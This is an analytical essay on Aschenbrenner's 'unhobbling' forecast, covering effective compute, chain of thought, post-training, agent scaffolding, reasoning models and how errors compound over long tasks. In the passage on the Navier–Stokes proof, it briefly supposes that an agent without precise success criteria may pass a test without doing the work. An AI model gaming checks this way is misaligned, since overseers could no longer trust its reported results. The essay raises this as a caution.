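# Objections to Leopold Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" forecast

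## What the forecast says and where unhobbling enters it

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a 165-page essay about where artificial intelligence is heading and what governments should do about it. In the first chapter, he forecasts that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by the end of 2027, which he calls "strikingly plausible". He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could fully take over his own job or his friends' jobs, and he expects such a system to handle more or less any remote job. The later chapters, on superintelligence, security and competition with China, largely build on the 2027 forecast.

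OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, in his telling for seeking outside comments on a safety document, and he launched an investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. His fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, but his letter to investors that November still predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He expects 2027 alone to bring about as much progress as the previous three years because AI already helps to develop AI, according to Huxiu's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter.

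The forecast concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In its main training run, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use for anything else. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, to shape how it uses what it learned. For instance, they may reward answers that people rate highly or that a program can check.

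### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner attributes AI progress to three drivers: more computing power for training, better algorithms, and "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model apply abilities it already has. He measures the first two in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, and half an OOM is about threefold.

If a lab trains a model with ten times more computation, that is one OOM. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, that counts as another. Multiply the two and the result is effective compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, define it as the increase in scale that would match a model's performance if nobody had improved the methods; their definition appears in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*

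The forecast compares the four years from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) with the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (sum of the above) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

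Aschenbrenner bases his past figures for computation on Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2. Algorithmic gains are harder to see because the leading labs have stopped publishing them, so he infers them from open research and falling prices. He thinks that a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars is very likely by 2027 and would add 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computation. He considers a cluster costing $100 billion or more plausible, and it would add 3. Computation and algorithmic efficiency have each grown by about half an OOM a year. Four years at those rates would add 4 OOMs in total, so his best guess of 5 requires either the larger cluster or larger algorithmic gains than expected.

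The chapter's headline number is five OOMs, a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner translates this into a level of ability by comparing models to children, a comparison he admits is flawed. He puts GPT-2 at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size, he argues, should lead to something like the level of a PhD or an expert.

The 100,000 figure excludes unhobbling. According to a note to the chapter's first graph, the curve shows only the growth in base models. Aschenbrenner proposes to trace all three drivers in units of effective compute, but he gives no total for unhobbling and only describes the change it brings. His conclusion still depends on it. He calls it "completely wrong" to picture 2027 as ChatGPT with a better model inside. By his own account, effective compute without unhobbling would produce an extremely clever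 chatbot, and unhobbling is the step from there to a colleague who does research.

### The evidence from 2022 to 2024

Aschenbrenner separates unhobbling from ordinary algorithmic progress. Ordinary progress, such as a more efficient training method, produces a better base model for the same money. Unhobbling starts with an existing base model and draws out its latent capability, meaning ability that the model is said to have but does not show in ordinary use. He gives the example of a person who would do badly on a hard maths problem if they had to answer with the first thing that came to mind, but much better with a scratchpad.

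A language model's scratchpad is its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved problems to imitate, with the steps written out. One of their test questions has a cafeteria with 23 apples that uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model shown only the answers to example problems replied 27, but when an example included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The method more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT and Google's PaLM on a standard set of such word problems. Aschenbrenner estimates the gain on maths and reasoning at more than 10x in effective compute.

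That experiment involved no retraining, which makes it about the clearest example of latent capability, though two findings complicate it a little. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Scores also did not improve when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, so the written steps did more than cue stored knowledge.

Aschenbrenner's largest multiplier comes from training on human ratings. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to users' prompts and rank the model's competing outputs. Researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to score well by its predictions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters preferred the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original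 GPT-3 with 175 billion. Aschenbrenner accurately describes this as equivalent, in rater preference, to a model over 100 times larger, though the 100 counts parameters, not training computation. The raters judged how well an answer served the request. On several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, the tuned models at first got slightly worse, until the researchers mixed some of the original training back in.

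He also cites scaffolding, which is software that has a model plan, call tools, check results and try again. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it. For longer work he points to Devin, a software-engineering agent from the start-up Cognition. An agent is a model that takes many actions in sequence towards a goal with little human help. The test was SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, where an attempt succeeds if the project's own tests pass afterwards. Aschenbrenner writes that GPT-4 alone solves about 2% and that Devin's scaffolding lifts this to 14–23%.

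Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains the range. Devin solved 79 of 570 issues, or 13.86%. It reached 23% on a sample of 100 when Cognition also gave it the tests it had to pass, but Cognition warned that this result is not comparable with others. The report's 1.96% baseline came from Anthropic's Claude 2, so comparing it with Devin's scores does not show how much a single model improved.

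Some other examples are simpler. The amount of text a model can take in at once grew from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a dictionary and grammar notes in its prompt, Gemini could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Later rounds of post-training raised GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from about 50% to 72%.

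The forecast relies mainly on two broader measurements. The first is a range of gains from 5x to 30x on relevant benchmarks (standard tests), from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which summarises a survey of the same name by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). These are compute-equivalent gains, meaning how many times more training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the technique being tested. On two sets of maths problems, for example, chain of thought helped a mid-sized PaLM model more than a ninefold increase in size would have, so the gain is about 9.

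Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results, not on their own experiments. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative taken together. They also found that the gains varied by task. One model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translator gained more than 20x on maths and factual questions but nothing on translation. The techniques were all cheap, with the extra training typically costing less than 1% as much as the original run.

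The second measurement, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the closest to the forecast because it tests agents built on the same base model. Aschenbrenner reports success rates of 5% for the GPT-4 base model, 20% for the version that OpenAI first released, and nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. METR (2024) used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small web service. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate from 5% to 30% by June 2023. METR's own improvements, which included better tools and a model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step, raised it to 38%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has trained the model competently for such work, although it still expected substantial room for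 improvement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that post-training greatly improves an agent's performance, but rather weak evidence about how much scaffolding can add afterwards.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the gains from unhobbling are hard to measure on the same scale as the other two drivers but are at least roughly as large. He adds that efficiency and unhobbling, the two kinds of algorithmic progress, may together account for most of the improvement on the current trend.

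### Three fixes still to come

Aschenbrenner thought that models were still badly hobbled in mid-2024. They had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer, and mostly answered without thinking first. He named three fixes that would turn chatbots into agents.

Aschenbrenner calls one limitation the onboarding problem. He argues that GPT-4 has the raw ability to do a fair part of many people's jobs, but that it resembles a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. After a month, that employee is useful. A model might gain similar context from very long inputs, which could include the company's documents, message history and code.

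The biggest of the three concerns test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of thought, tens of thousands to half a workday, hundreds of thousands to a working week, and millions to several months. He estimates that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently before it got stuck or went off track. Months of work would require about four orders of magnitude more tokens. He calls this gap an overhang because he thinks models are close to being able to use those extra tokens.

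He then estimates how much training compute the overhang could replace. In 2021 research on the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training. Office work is very different from a board game, but he reasons that if a similar ratio held for language models, 4 OOMs at test time would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs of training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

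Aschenbrenner suggests that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might unlock the ability to work on long projects, by teaching the model to notice its mistakes, make plans and search among solutions. He says the model "already has most of the raw capabilities" and needs only a few extra skills. In a footnote, he grants that the internet holds very little record of anyone's complete reasoning over a month-long project, so the skill will need a new kind of training. This is in some tension with his claim that most of the ability is already present. The ability to complete long tasks now has a standard measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

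He considers the last fix, using a computer, the most straightforward. Models that handle images as well as text would operate a computer as a person does, joining video calls, sending messages and using the company's software.

Together, the three should produce something like a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, learns how it operates as a new employee would, and works alone for weeks to finish a large project. The base model might not have to be much better than GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expects the economic effect to come suddenly, because firms must rebuild their routines to use partly capable tools but could use a remote worker without doing so.

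### The hedges, and the argument in four premises

Aschenbrenner's tone in the chapter is confident, but he follows a flat statement that AGI is on course for 2027 with a paragraph of real qualifications. He calls unhobbling the "hardest to quantify" of his three drivers. He writes that it may not go as far as he hopes, which would leave the world with "merely expert chatbots", and that the supply of unhobbling fixes is probably finite. He does not know how well Devin works in practice. He sees a very real chance that progress stalls as labs run out of text to train on. He also writes that AGI could arrive before 2027 if there is a simple way to unlock long stretches of thinking.

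Aschenbrenner never lays out the unhobbling argument step by step. As reconstructed here, it needs four premises, all of which could be false even if effective compute grows as fast as he forecasts.

1. The missing ability is latent. Models already have most of what a long project takes, and what holds them back is the way people train and use them after the main run.
2. The gains from unhobbling are comparable in size to those from computing power and from algorithmic efficiency.
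3. Small fixes, of the kind that produced chain of thought and the chatbot, will unlock tasks that last weeks or months.
4. An agent with those fixes can do remote jobs, including the job of an AI researcher.

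## Whether the gains can be measured and added up

The forecast rests on the premise that unhobbling contributes about as much as computing power or better algorithms, and comparing them requires a common unit. Aschenbrenner proposes effective compute at the start of his count but admits twelve pages later that unhobbling is hard to measure in that unit.

### Orders of magnitude of what?

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase, which means little unless the quantity that grew is specified. In the chapter, that quantity is sometimes training computation, which a lab could count operation by operation, and sometimes the saving from a better algorithm. The chapter's graph also sets the OOMs beside labels such as "preschooler" and "smart high schooler", which makes them look like a measure of ability. A 100,000-fold increase in computation is a matter of chips and money, but more careful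 counting won't show whether it would produce anything like the step from school to a research job.

Most of this can be fixed. Savings from better algorithms convert directly into OOMs, and the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated allow unhobbling to be expressed in OOMs too, so the unit has some meaning. But each of those gains is measured on a particular test, and a different test can give a very different answer.

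The comparison with children has a worse problem, which is that it is close to unfalsifiable on its own. Aschenbrenner grants that GPT-4 fails at some tasks that a smart high-school student can do, but he attributes most of those failures to hobbling: "The raw intelligence is (mostly) there". On that reading, the high-school label describes a hypothetical model with all its fixes installed, which nobody could use in 2024, and any failure can be blamed on hobbling. The forecast is easier to test because he names the fixes (onboarding, longer thinking and computer use) and gives a date. If agents had all three by the end of 2027 and still couldn't carry out a project lasting weeks, the forecast would be wrong.

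The word "unhobbling" is unhelpful because it suggests that something had been holding the model back. Asking what a system could do with the right tools is useful, especially when assessing its dangers, since somebody will probably supply the tools eventually. But it is odd to conclude that the system had those abilities all along. Davidson and colleagues' gain of more than 20x on maths comes from Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that used a calculator to beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The 20x is a reasonable measure of how much the calculator helped, but rather weak evidence about what the model could already do.

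### What each multiplier measured

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and often couldn't calculate a gain exactly. When a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, they used the ratio of the two models' training computation as a lower bound on the gain. Many of their figures, including most of those below, are therefore minimums.

| Technique | Largest gain | Gain on other tests | Running cost per answer |
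|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings (InstructGPT) | over 3,900x, following instructions | over 130x on some language tests, none on many | unchanged |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | over 67x, maths | about 5x, science and engineering | unchanged |
| The same, plus a majority vote among many answers | over 2,000x, maths | over 6x, science and engineering | over 64x for maths, over 16x for science and engineering |
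| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26x, one maths test | no estimate | 200x |
| Agent software that searches among attempts (LATS) | over 10x, short programming problems | no estimate | about 80x |

Aschenbrenner's figure of more than 100x for training on human ratings is based only on raters' preferences. The same training is worth more than 3.5 orders of magnitude on tests of instruction following, but nothing on many tests of language skill. An average of these gains would depend almost entirely on the choice of tests.

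The "simple scaffolding" that Aschenbrenner credits with taking GPT-3.5 past GPT-4 was LATS, which uses about 80 times as much compute per answer (last column). Davidson and colleagues found that techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either for extra training or in use.

Each gain is also specific to a family and size of model. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the original experiment and left open how it would change with more training. They also warn that a technique with a fivefold gain on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the training. More training tends to help with nearly every task, whereas access to a calculator helps mostly with arithmetic.

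### Stacking the techniques

Aschenbrenner's claim about the size of unhobbling gains requires several techniques to work together. He quotes gains of 5x to 30x, which is 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). One such technique roughly matches his estimate of 1 to 2 OOMs for algorithmic efficiency between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 OOMs over the same period, and matching that would take three to six techniques whose gains add up in full.

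There is no general reason to expect this. A scratchpad and a calculator both prevent arithmetic slips, so a model that has one should gain less from the other. Other pairs may help each other. The table's one direct example is the pair of rows for cleaned scientific text with and without voting. Adding voting raised the gain from about 5x to just over 6x on science and engineering, but from 67x to over 2,000x on maths. Voting therefore added very little on science and engineering but multiplied the gain by something like 30 on maths, although the bounds are too loose for the exact ratio to mean much.

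Davidson and colleagues expect researchers to keep combining techniques successfully, but they call the total improvement an open question. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary study prompted by the work of the AI-risk organisation SaferAI, tried to forecast these gains and ran into much the same problem. It lists problems with the metric itself, guessed parameters, and a poorly defined "average task". It concludes that the existing data are insufficient and that experiments are needed, particularly on how the techniques combine.

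### Gains that fit in two columns

Adding up the gains also requires counting each improvement only once, but Aschenbrenner doesn't always keep his three categories separate in his examples.

Aschenbrenner measures future progress against the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which already includes an unhobbling. GPT-2 was a base model, while the GPT-4 that he compares to a smart high-school student was a chatbot with post-training. In his summary he attributes the jump to both effective compute and unhobbling, but in his introduction he writes that another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute will produce another jump of the same size, and he counts the change from chatbot to agent as an additional gain. If post-training produced part of the first jump, effective compute alone should produce a somewhat smaller one the second time. How much smaller depends on the task. Training on human ratings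 added nothing on many language tests, so it may have contributed little to GPT-4's exam results. But in METR's tests of agents, by Aschenbrenner's figures, the GPT-4 that OpenAI first released succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the base model.

Aschenbrenner uses the MATH benchmark to illustrate both algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling. For algorithmic efficiency, he estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on it fell nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years, about 20x from Google's Minerva model to GPT-4 and about 30x from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Minerva had needed 64 attempts at each problem and a majority vote, and the 20x is essentially his estimate of what those extra attempts cost. Yet Davidson and colleagues count Minerva's combination of cleaned data and voting as a post-training enhancement, and credit it with a gain of over 2,000x. For unhobbling, Aschenbrenner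 cites GPT-4's rise from 50% to 72% on MATH. This overlap doesn't directly inflate his totals, because his estimate of half an OOM a year for algorithms comes from other data, but it does make it hard to tell whether a better MATH score should count as algorithmic efficiency or unhobbling.

Aschenbrenner lists longer context as an unhobbling, and in the same entry he calls it "effectively a large compute efficiency gain". His evidence is a graph of how well Gemini predicts text as its context grows. Researchers measure ordinary algorithmic progress with the same kind of score. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, for instance, compares versions of a small GPT-2 by their errors in predicting web text. Aschenbrenner defines ordinary algorithmic progress as whatever produces a better base model, and longer context seems to fit that definition at least as well as it fits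 unhobbling.

Chain of thought raises a different difficulty because it helps large models more than small ones. OOMs can be added up only if a technique multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every model size. If a technique makes a model trained with computation C perform like one trained with m times as much, then log(mC) = log C + log m, and unhobbling adds log m OOMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this for ordinary software improvements by shifting the curve of ability against computation sideways by some factor. For chain of thought, m was about 1 in small models and at least 9 in a mid-sized PaLM, so the number of OOMs to add depends on how much computation was used to train the model.

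Aschenbrenner treats scale and unhobbling as substitutes, so that more of either produces more usable ability, but they may be closer to complements. Nobody would have put much effort into teaching GPT-2 to operate a computer, because it was too weak to do anything useful with one. A stronger base model makes new fixes worth developing, and until someone develops them, much of its extra ability may not show. In that case a good fix would release more ability than a simple sum predicts, which could work in Aschenbrenner's favour. Failing to find one would also matter more, because part of the money spent on a larger training run would be wasted.

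### What reasoning models added

The best measurement since the essay comes from reasoning models, which developers train by reward to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating training computation to test scores in OpenAI's GPT series, then used it to estimate how much more training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9x. The paper also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training. Its central estimate across the tests was about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x.

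One OOM is a large gain from a single technique, especially since the researchers think the extra training most likely added less than 20% to the computation. On these tests, they consider the gain plausibly larger than that from the Transformer, the network design these models use. They also call several things about their method "quite suspicious". They had to guess which base model lay behind each reasoning model, and they could not cleanly separate the effects of better training and longer thinking. About 10% of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped with writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks also tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, where this kind of training works best, so the average over benchmarks probably overstates the benefit.

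The fitted curve is necessary because test scores do not convert directly into OOMs. Aschenbrenner gives no yearly rate for unhobbling, and the ratio between published scores cannot supply one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning alone, raising the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Accuracy rose 4.5-fold with no change to the main training run, but that does not mean effective compute rose by the same factor. A model that started at 50% could at most double its score, however good the technique.

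The amount of extra training computation that would produce the same rise depends on how quickly scores on that test improve with training. If scores follow an S-shaped curve of the kind that Epoch AI fitted, and ten times more training would take a model from 50% to 73%, then going from 15.6% to 71.0% is equivalent to about 380x more training. If ten times more training would take the model from 50% to 88%, the same rise is equivalent to only about 20x. Epoch AI also points out that there isn't enough text to train a leading model with many OOMs more computation, so for very large gains, the model in the comparison could not exist.

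Reasoning training also makes it harder to separate algorithmic progress from unhobbling. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts algorithmic progress at 1.76 OOMs a year, more than three times Aschenbrenner's figure. It tracks the smallest amount of training computation any model has used to reach a given score on an index of benchmarks. Because the newer models include reasoning models, some of the apparent savings in training come from unhobbling, and some come from moving computation from training to use. Counting all 1.76 OOMs as algorithmic progress and then adding more for unhobbling would therefore count the gains from reasoning twice.

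Progress did speed up, whatever the right unit is. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its own capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. This is decent evidence that unhobbling is a major driver, though the timing alone can't separate its effect from that of everything else the labs were improving.

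### Trading thinking time for training

In his most ambitious conversion, Aschenbrenner estimates that 4 orders of magnitude of extra thinking would be worth about 3 orders of magnitude of training if language models behave as programs for the board game Hex did in Jones's 2021 work. Hex has fixed rules and every game ends with a winner, so a program can use extra time to look further ahead and check which lines of play win. A researcher planning months of work has no equally reliable way to check a plan.

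Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check. Extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20, or 1 to 1.3 OOMs. The researchers attribute roughly half of the overall gain to longer thinking and half to the training. Their central estimate of the overall gain is 10x, so longer thinking accounts for about 3x, or half an OOM. At this rate, 4 OOMs of thinking would replace 1.5 to 2 OOMs of training, well short of 3. The Hex rate could still be right, since the top of Epoch AI's range would roughly match it. Nobody has shown that either rate holds across 4 OOMs.

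Even at the Hex rate, training and thinking add to costs differently. A lab pays for a training run once, but it pays for thinking every time someone uses the model. Elsewhere in the chapter, Aschenbrenner uses a rule of thumb, which he calls naive, that the cost of running a model grows by half as many OOMs as its training compute. Three more OOMs of training would then make each token about 30 times as expensive, while four more OOMs of thinking would make each task 10,000 times as expensive.

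This hardly matters for a single project. At GPT-4's launch price of $60 per million output tokens, 3 million tokens would cost $180, far less than several months of a researcher's salary, even if rereading all that text added a good deal to the bill. It matters more for the essay's next chapter, in which hundreds of millions of AI systems automate AI research. On these figures, the same chips could handle only about 1/300 as many tasks if the improvement came from longer thinking rather than more training.

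## Whether the missing abilities are latent, and whether errors accumulate

Longer thinking helps only if a model can use it well, and in 2024 many of the essay's critics doubted that models could. Some thought models lacked the abilities Aschenbrenner hoped to unlock. Others thought even a capable agent would make too many mistakes to finish a project lasting weeks.

### The case that something is missing

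Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published a reply, *AGI by 2027?*, a day after the essay came out. He wrote that GPT-4 does some things better than a smart high-school student and some worse, but does very few reliably. He wouldn't hire it, even with a robot body, for most of the jobs students do in shops and restaurants. His main objection was that the forecast assumes steady progress on problems nobody had solved, including planning, reasoning and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). He also thought progress had already slowed, because no model of 2024 beat GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had beaten the best models of 2020.

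Marcus has argued for years that this unreliability comes from deep learning itself. A neural network learns statistical patterns and has no explicit store of facts and rules to check its answers against. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in ordinary computer programs. A lot then depends on whether a language model that writes and runs code counts as neurosymbolic. Marcus thinks it does. His *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) credits such tools with much of the recent improvement. In April 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", according to YesPress' *Gary Marcus*.

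Marcus and Aschenbrenner disagree less about what works than their tone suggests. Both expect large gains from the software around a model. Aschenbrenner thinks this software releases abilities the model already has, while Marcus thinks it makes up for abilities the model lacks. Marcus still thinks AGI is far off. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, accuses those who say it has arrived of mistaking benchmark scores for flexibility. He has also bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, that AI won't be able to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000.

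Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (Lawfare, 2024) argues that each unhobbling fix presupposes the judgement it is meant to supply. Internet access doesn't teach a model when to look something up or which source to trust, and chain of thought helps only if the model picks the right sub-questions and answers each one correctly. Kannegieter also lists failures that he takes as evidence that models match patterns and don't reason. Models that had learned "A is B" could not work out that B is A, GPT-4 did badly at arithmetic with five-digit numbers, and the best AI score on the ARC abstract puzzles was 43%, against an average of 84% for people.

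This argument is a little too strong. If a model needed good judgement before chain of thought could help, the technique would not have helped models that lacked it, yet it more than doubled scores on word problems without retraining. A model only has to be better at choosing the next small step than at guessing the whole answer. Tools also give feedback, and a model needs only modest judgement to react to an error message. Some of the examples are also out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series.

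Aschenbrenner takes encouragement from AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level. Kannegieter objects that most work, unlike Go or Hex, doesn't give a program a clear win or loss to learn from, and this point has held up better than the previous one.

Other early readers accepted that models would soon take in long documents and operate computers, but thought this would achieve little while models kept losing track of what they were doing. They thought the essay's plan to have models think for millions of tokens while staying on track merely restated this problem, and that its only concrete proposal was "a small amount" of reinforcement learning. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, one of them conceded that Aschenbrenner had apparently known more than he could say.

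### Agents in 2023 and 2024

Sceptics could point to many failures in the agents of the time. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, carry them out and decide what to do next. It became very popular within weeks, but it often got stuck repeating the same steps.

*GAIA* (2023), by Mialon and colleagues, measured the problem with 466 questions that are easy for a person but take several steps, such as finding a fact on a website and combining it with a figure from a spreadsheet. People answered 92% correctly. GPT-4 answered 15% with plug-in tools that the researchers chose by hand for each question. As we would expect if Kannegieter is right, AutoGPT, which had to choose its own tools, did worse, scoring about 14% on the easiest questions and almost nothing on the rest.

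Devin, the software agent that Aschenbrenner cites, did poorly in an independent trial. Three researchers at Answer.AI, a small AI lab, gave it 20 tasks and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 results were unclear. One task was to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support. Devin didn't notice this and spent more than a day trying different approaches and inventing features that didn't exist.

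This undermines Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a model not much better than GPT-4 might be enough, though it doesn't refute a forecast about 2027. People had been writing scaffolding for GPT-4 for well over a year, and the model still could not do this kind of work.

### Earlier walls

Aschenbrenner's general answer is that deep learning has repeatedly overcome the limits people predicted for it. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects his examples. The researchers who released the MATH benchmark in 2021 expected that real progress would need new algorithmic ideas from the wider research community. Within a year the best score had risen from 5% to 50%, when professional forecasters had expected 12.7%. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, was on course to lose one after GPT-4 got an A on his exam.

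In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admits that forecasts she made in January already looked much too conservative by March. When Marcus argued in The New York Times that GPT-5 was a disappointment, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* replied that GPT-5 improved only slightly on o3 but hugely on the original GPT-4, and was on trend.

This is good evidence that confident predictions of a plateau deserve little trust. It is much weaker evidence that the missing abilities are latent, because models can also get past an apparent limit when somebody invents a new method. Google's Minerva reached 50% on MATH partly through chain of thought, which was only a few months old, so the benchmark's creators were arguably right that new ideas were necessary and wrong only about how long they would take. The examples also leave out problems that persisted. Kannegieter points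 out that hallucination had troubled the field for years without going away.

### How errors compound

Kannegieter also argues that hallucinations accumulate. An AI researcher that occasionally invents a result and then builds on it would soon produce useless work. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the project, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
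|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A project of several weeks can easily involve thousands of steps, so an agent that seems excellent at tasks lasting an afternoon could still fail at those lasting a month.

The weak assumption is that one mistake ruins the project. People often make mistakes and still finish their projects, because they notice most of their errors. Suppose an agent errs at a rate e per step but catches and repairs a share c of its errors. Its chance of success over n steps is then (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and nine errors in ten repaired, the effective error rate is 0.1%, which moves the agent from the middle column to the right-hand one and lets it handle projects about ten times as long at the same success rate. This is why Aschenbrenner's remark about teaching models to notice their mistakes matters so much to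 his forecast.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because one error may cause others. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To remove the need for planning, they gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which few words to look up at each turn and add to a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record, so the models' earlier errors were partly causing later ones. Using larger models did not fix this, but letting models reason before each answer largely did. Kannegieter was therefore right that errors build on errors, at least in the models he knew, and Aschenbrenner had proposed the fix that largely worked.

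OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is an extreme case of error-catching. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents solved a famous problem about these equations in 88 hours. At any plausible error rate per step, uncaught mistakes should have ruined that much work. But a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, can reject any argument that doesn't hold. Most of the agents can also fail as long as a few succeed.

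In the sceptical blog post *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026), jay kruer calls pure mathematics the best case for agents for this reason. Mathematicians had spent decades making the problem's statement precise, and the checker is very hard to fool. Elsewhere, somebody has to write down exactly what counts as success, or the agent may find a way to pass the test without doing the work. Writing this down can take more effort than the work itself. According to kruer, a typical processor project has about three engineers writing specifications and checking the design for each one who designs. This seems a sound objection to treating the proof as typical. The proof still gives Aschenbrenner considerable support, since errors evidently don't make long projects impossible in principle.

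### Time horizons and half-lives

The best data on longer tasks come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers well-specified tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human, mostly by paying skilled people to do the tasks, then fits a curve for how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

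GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra, who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Her median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, three more doublings would bring the horizon to about two months of work in the second half of 2027, which is close to Aschenbrenner's schedule.

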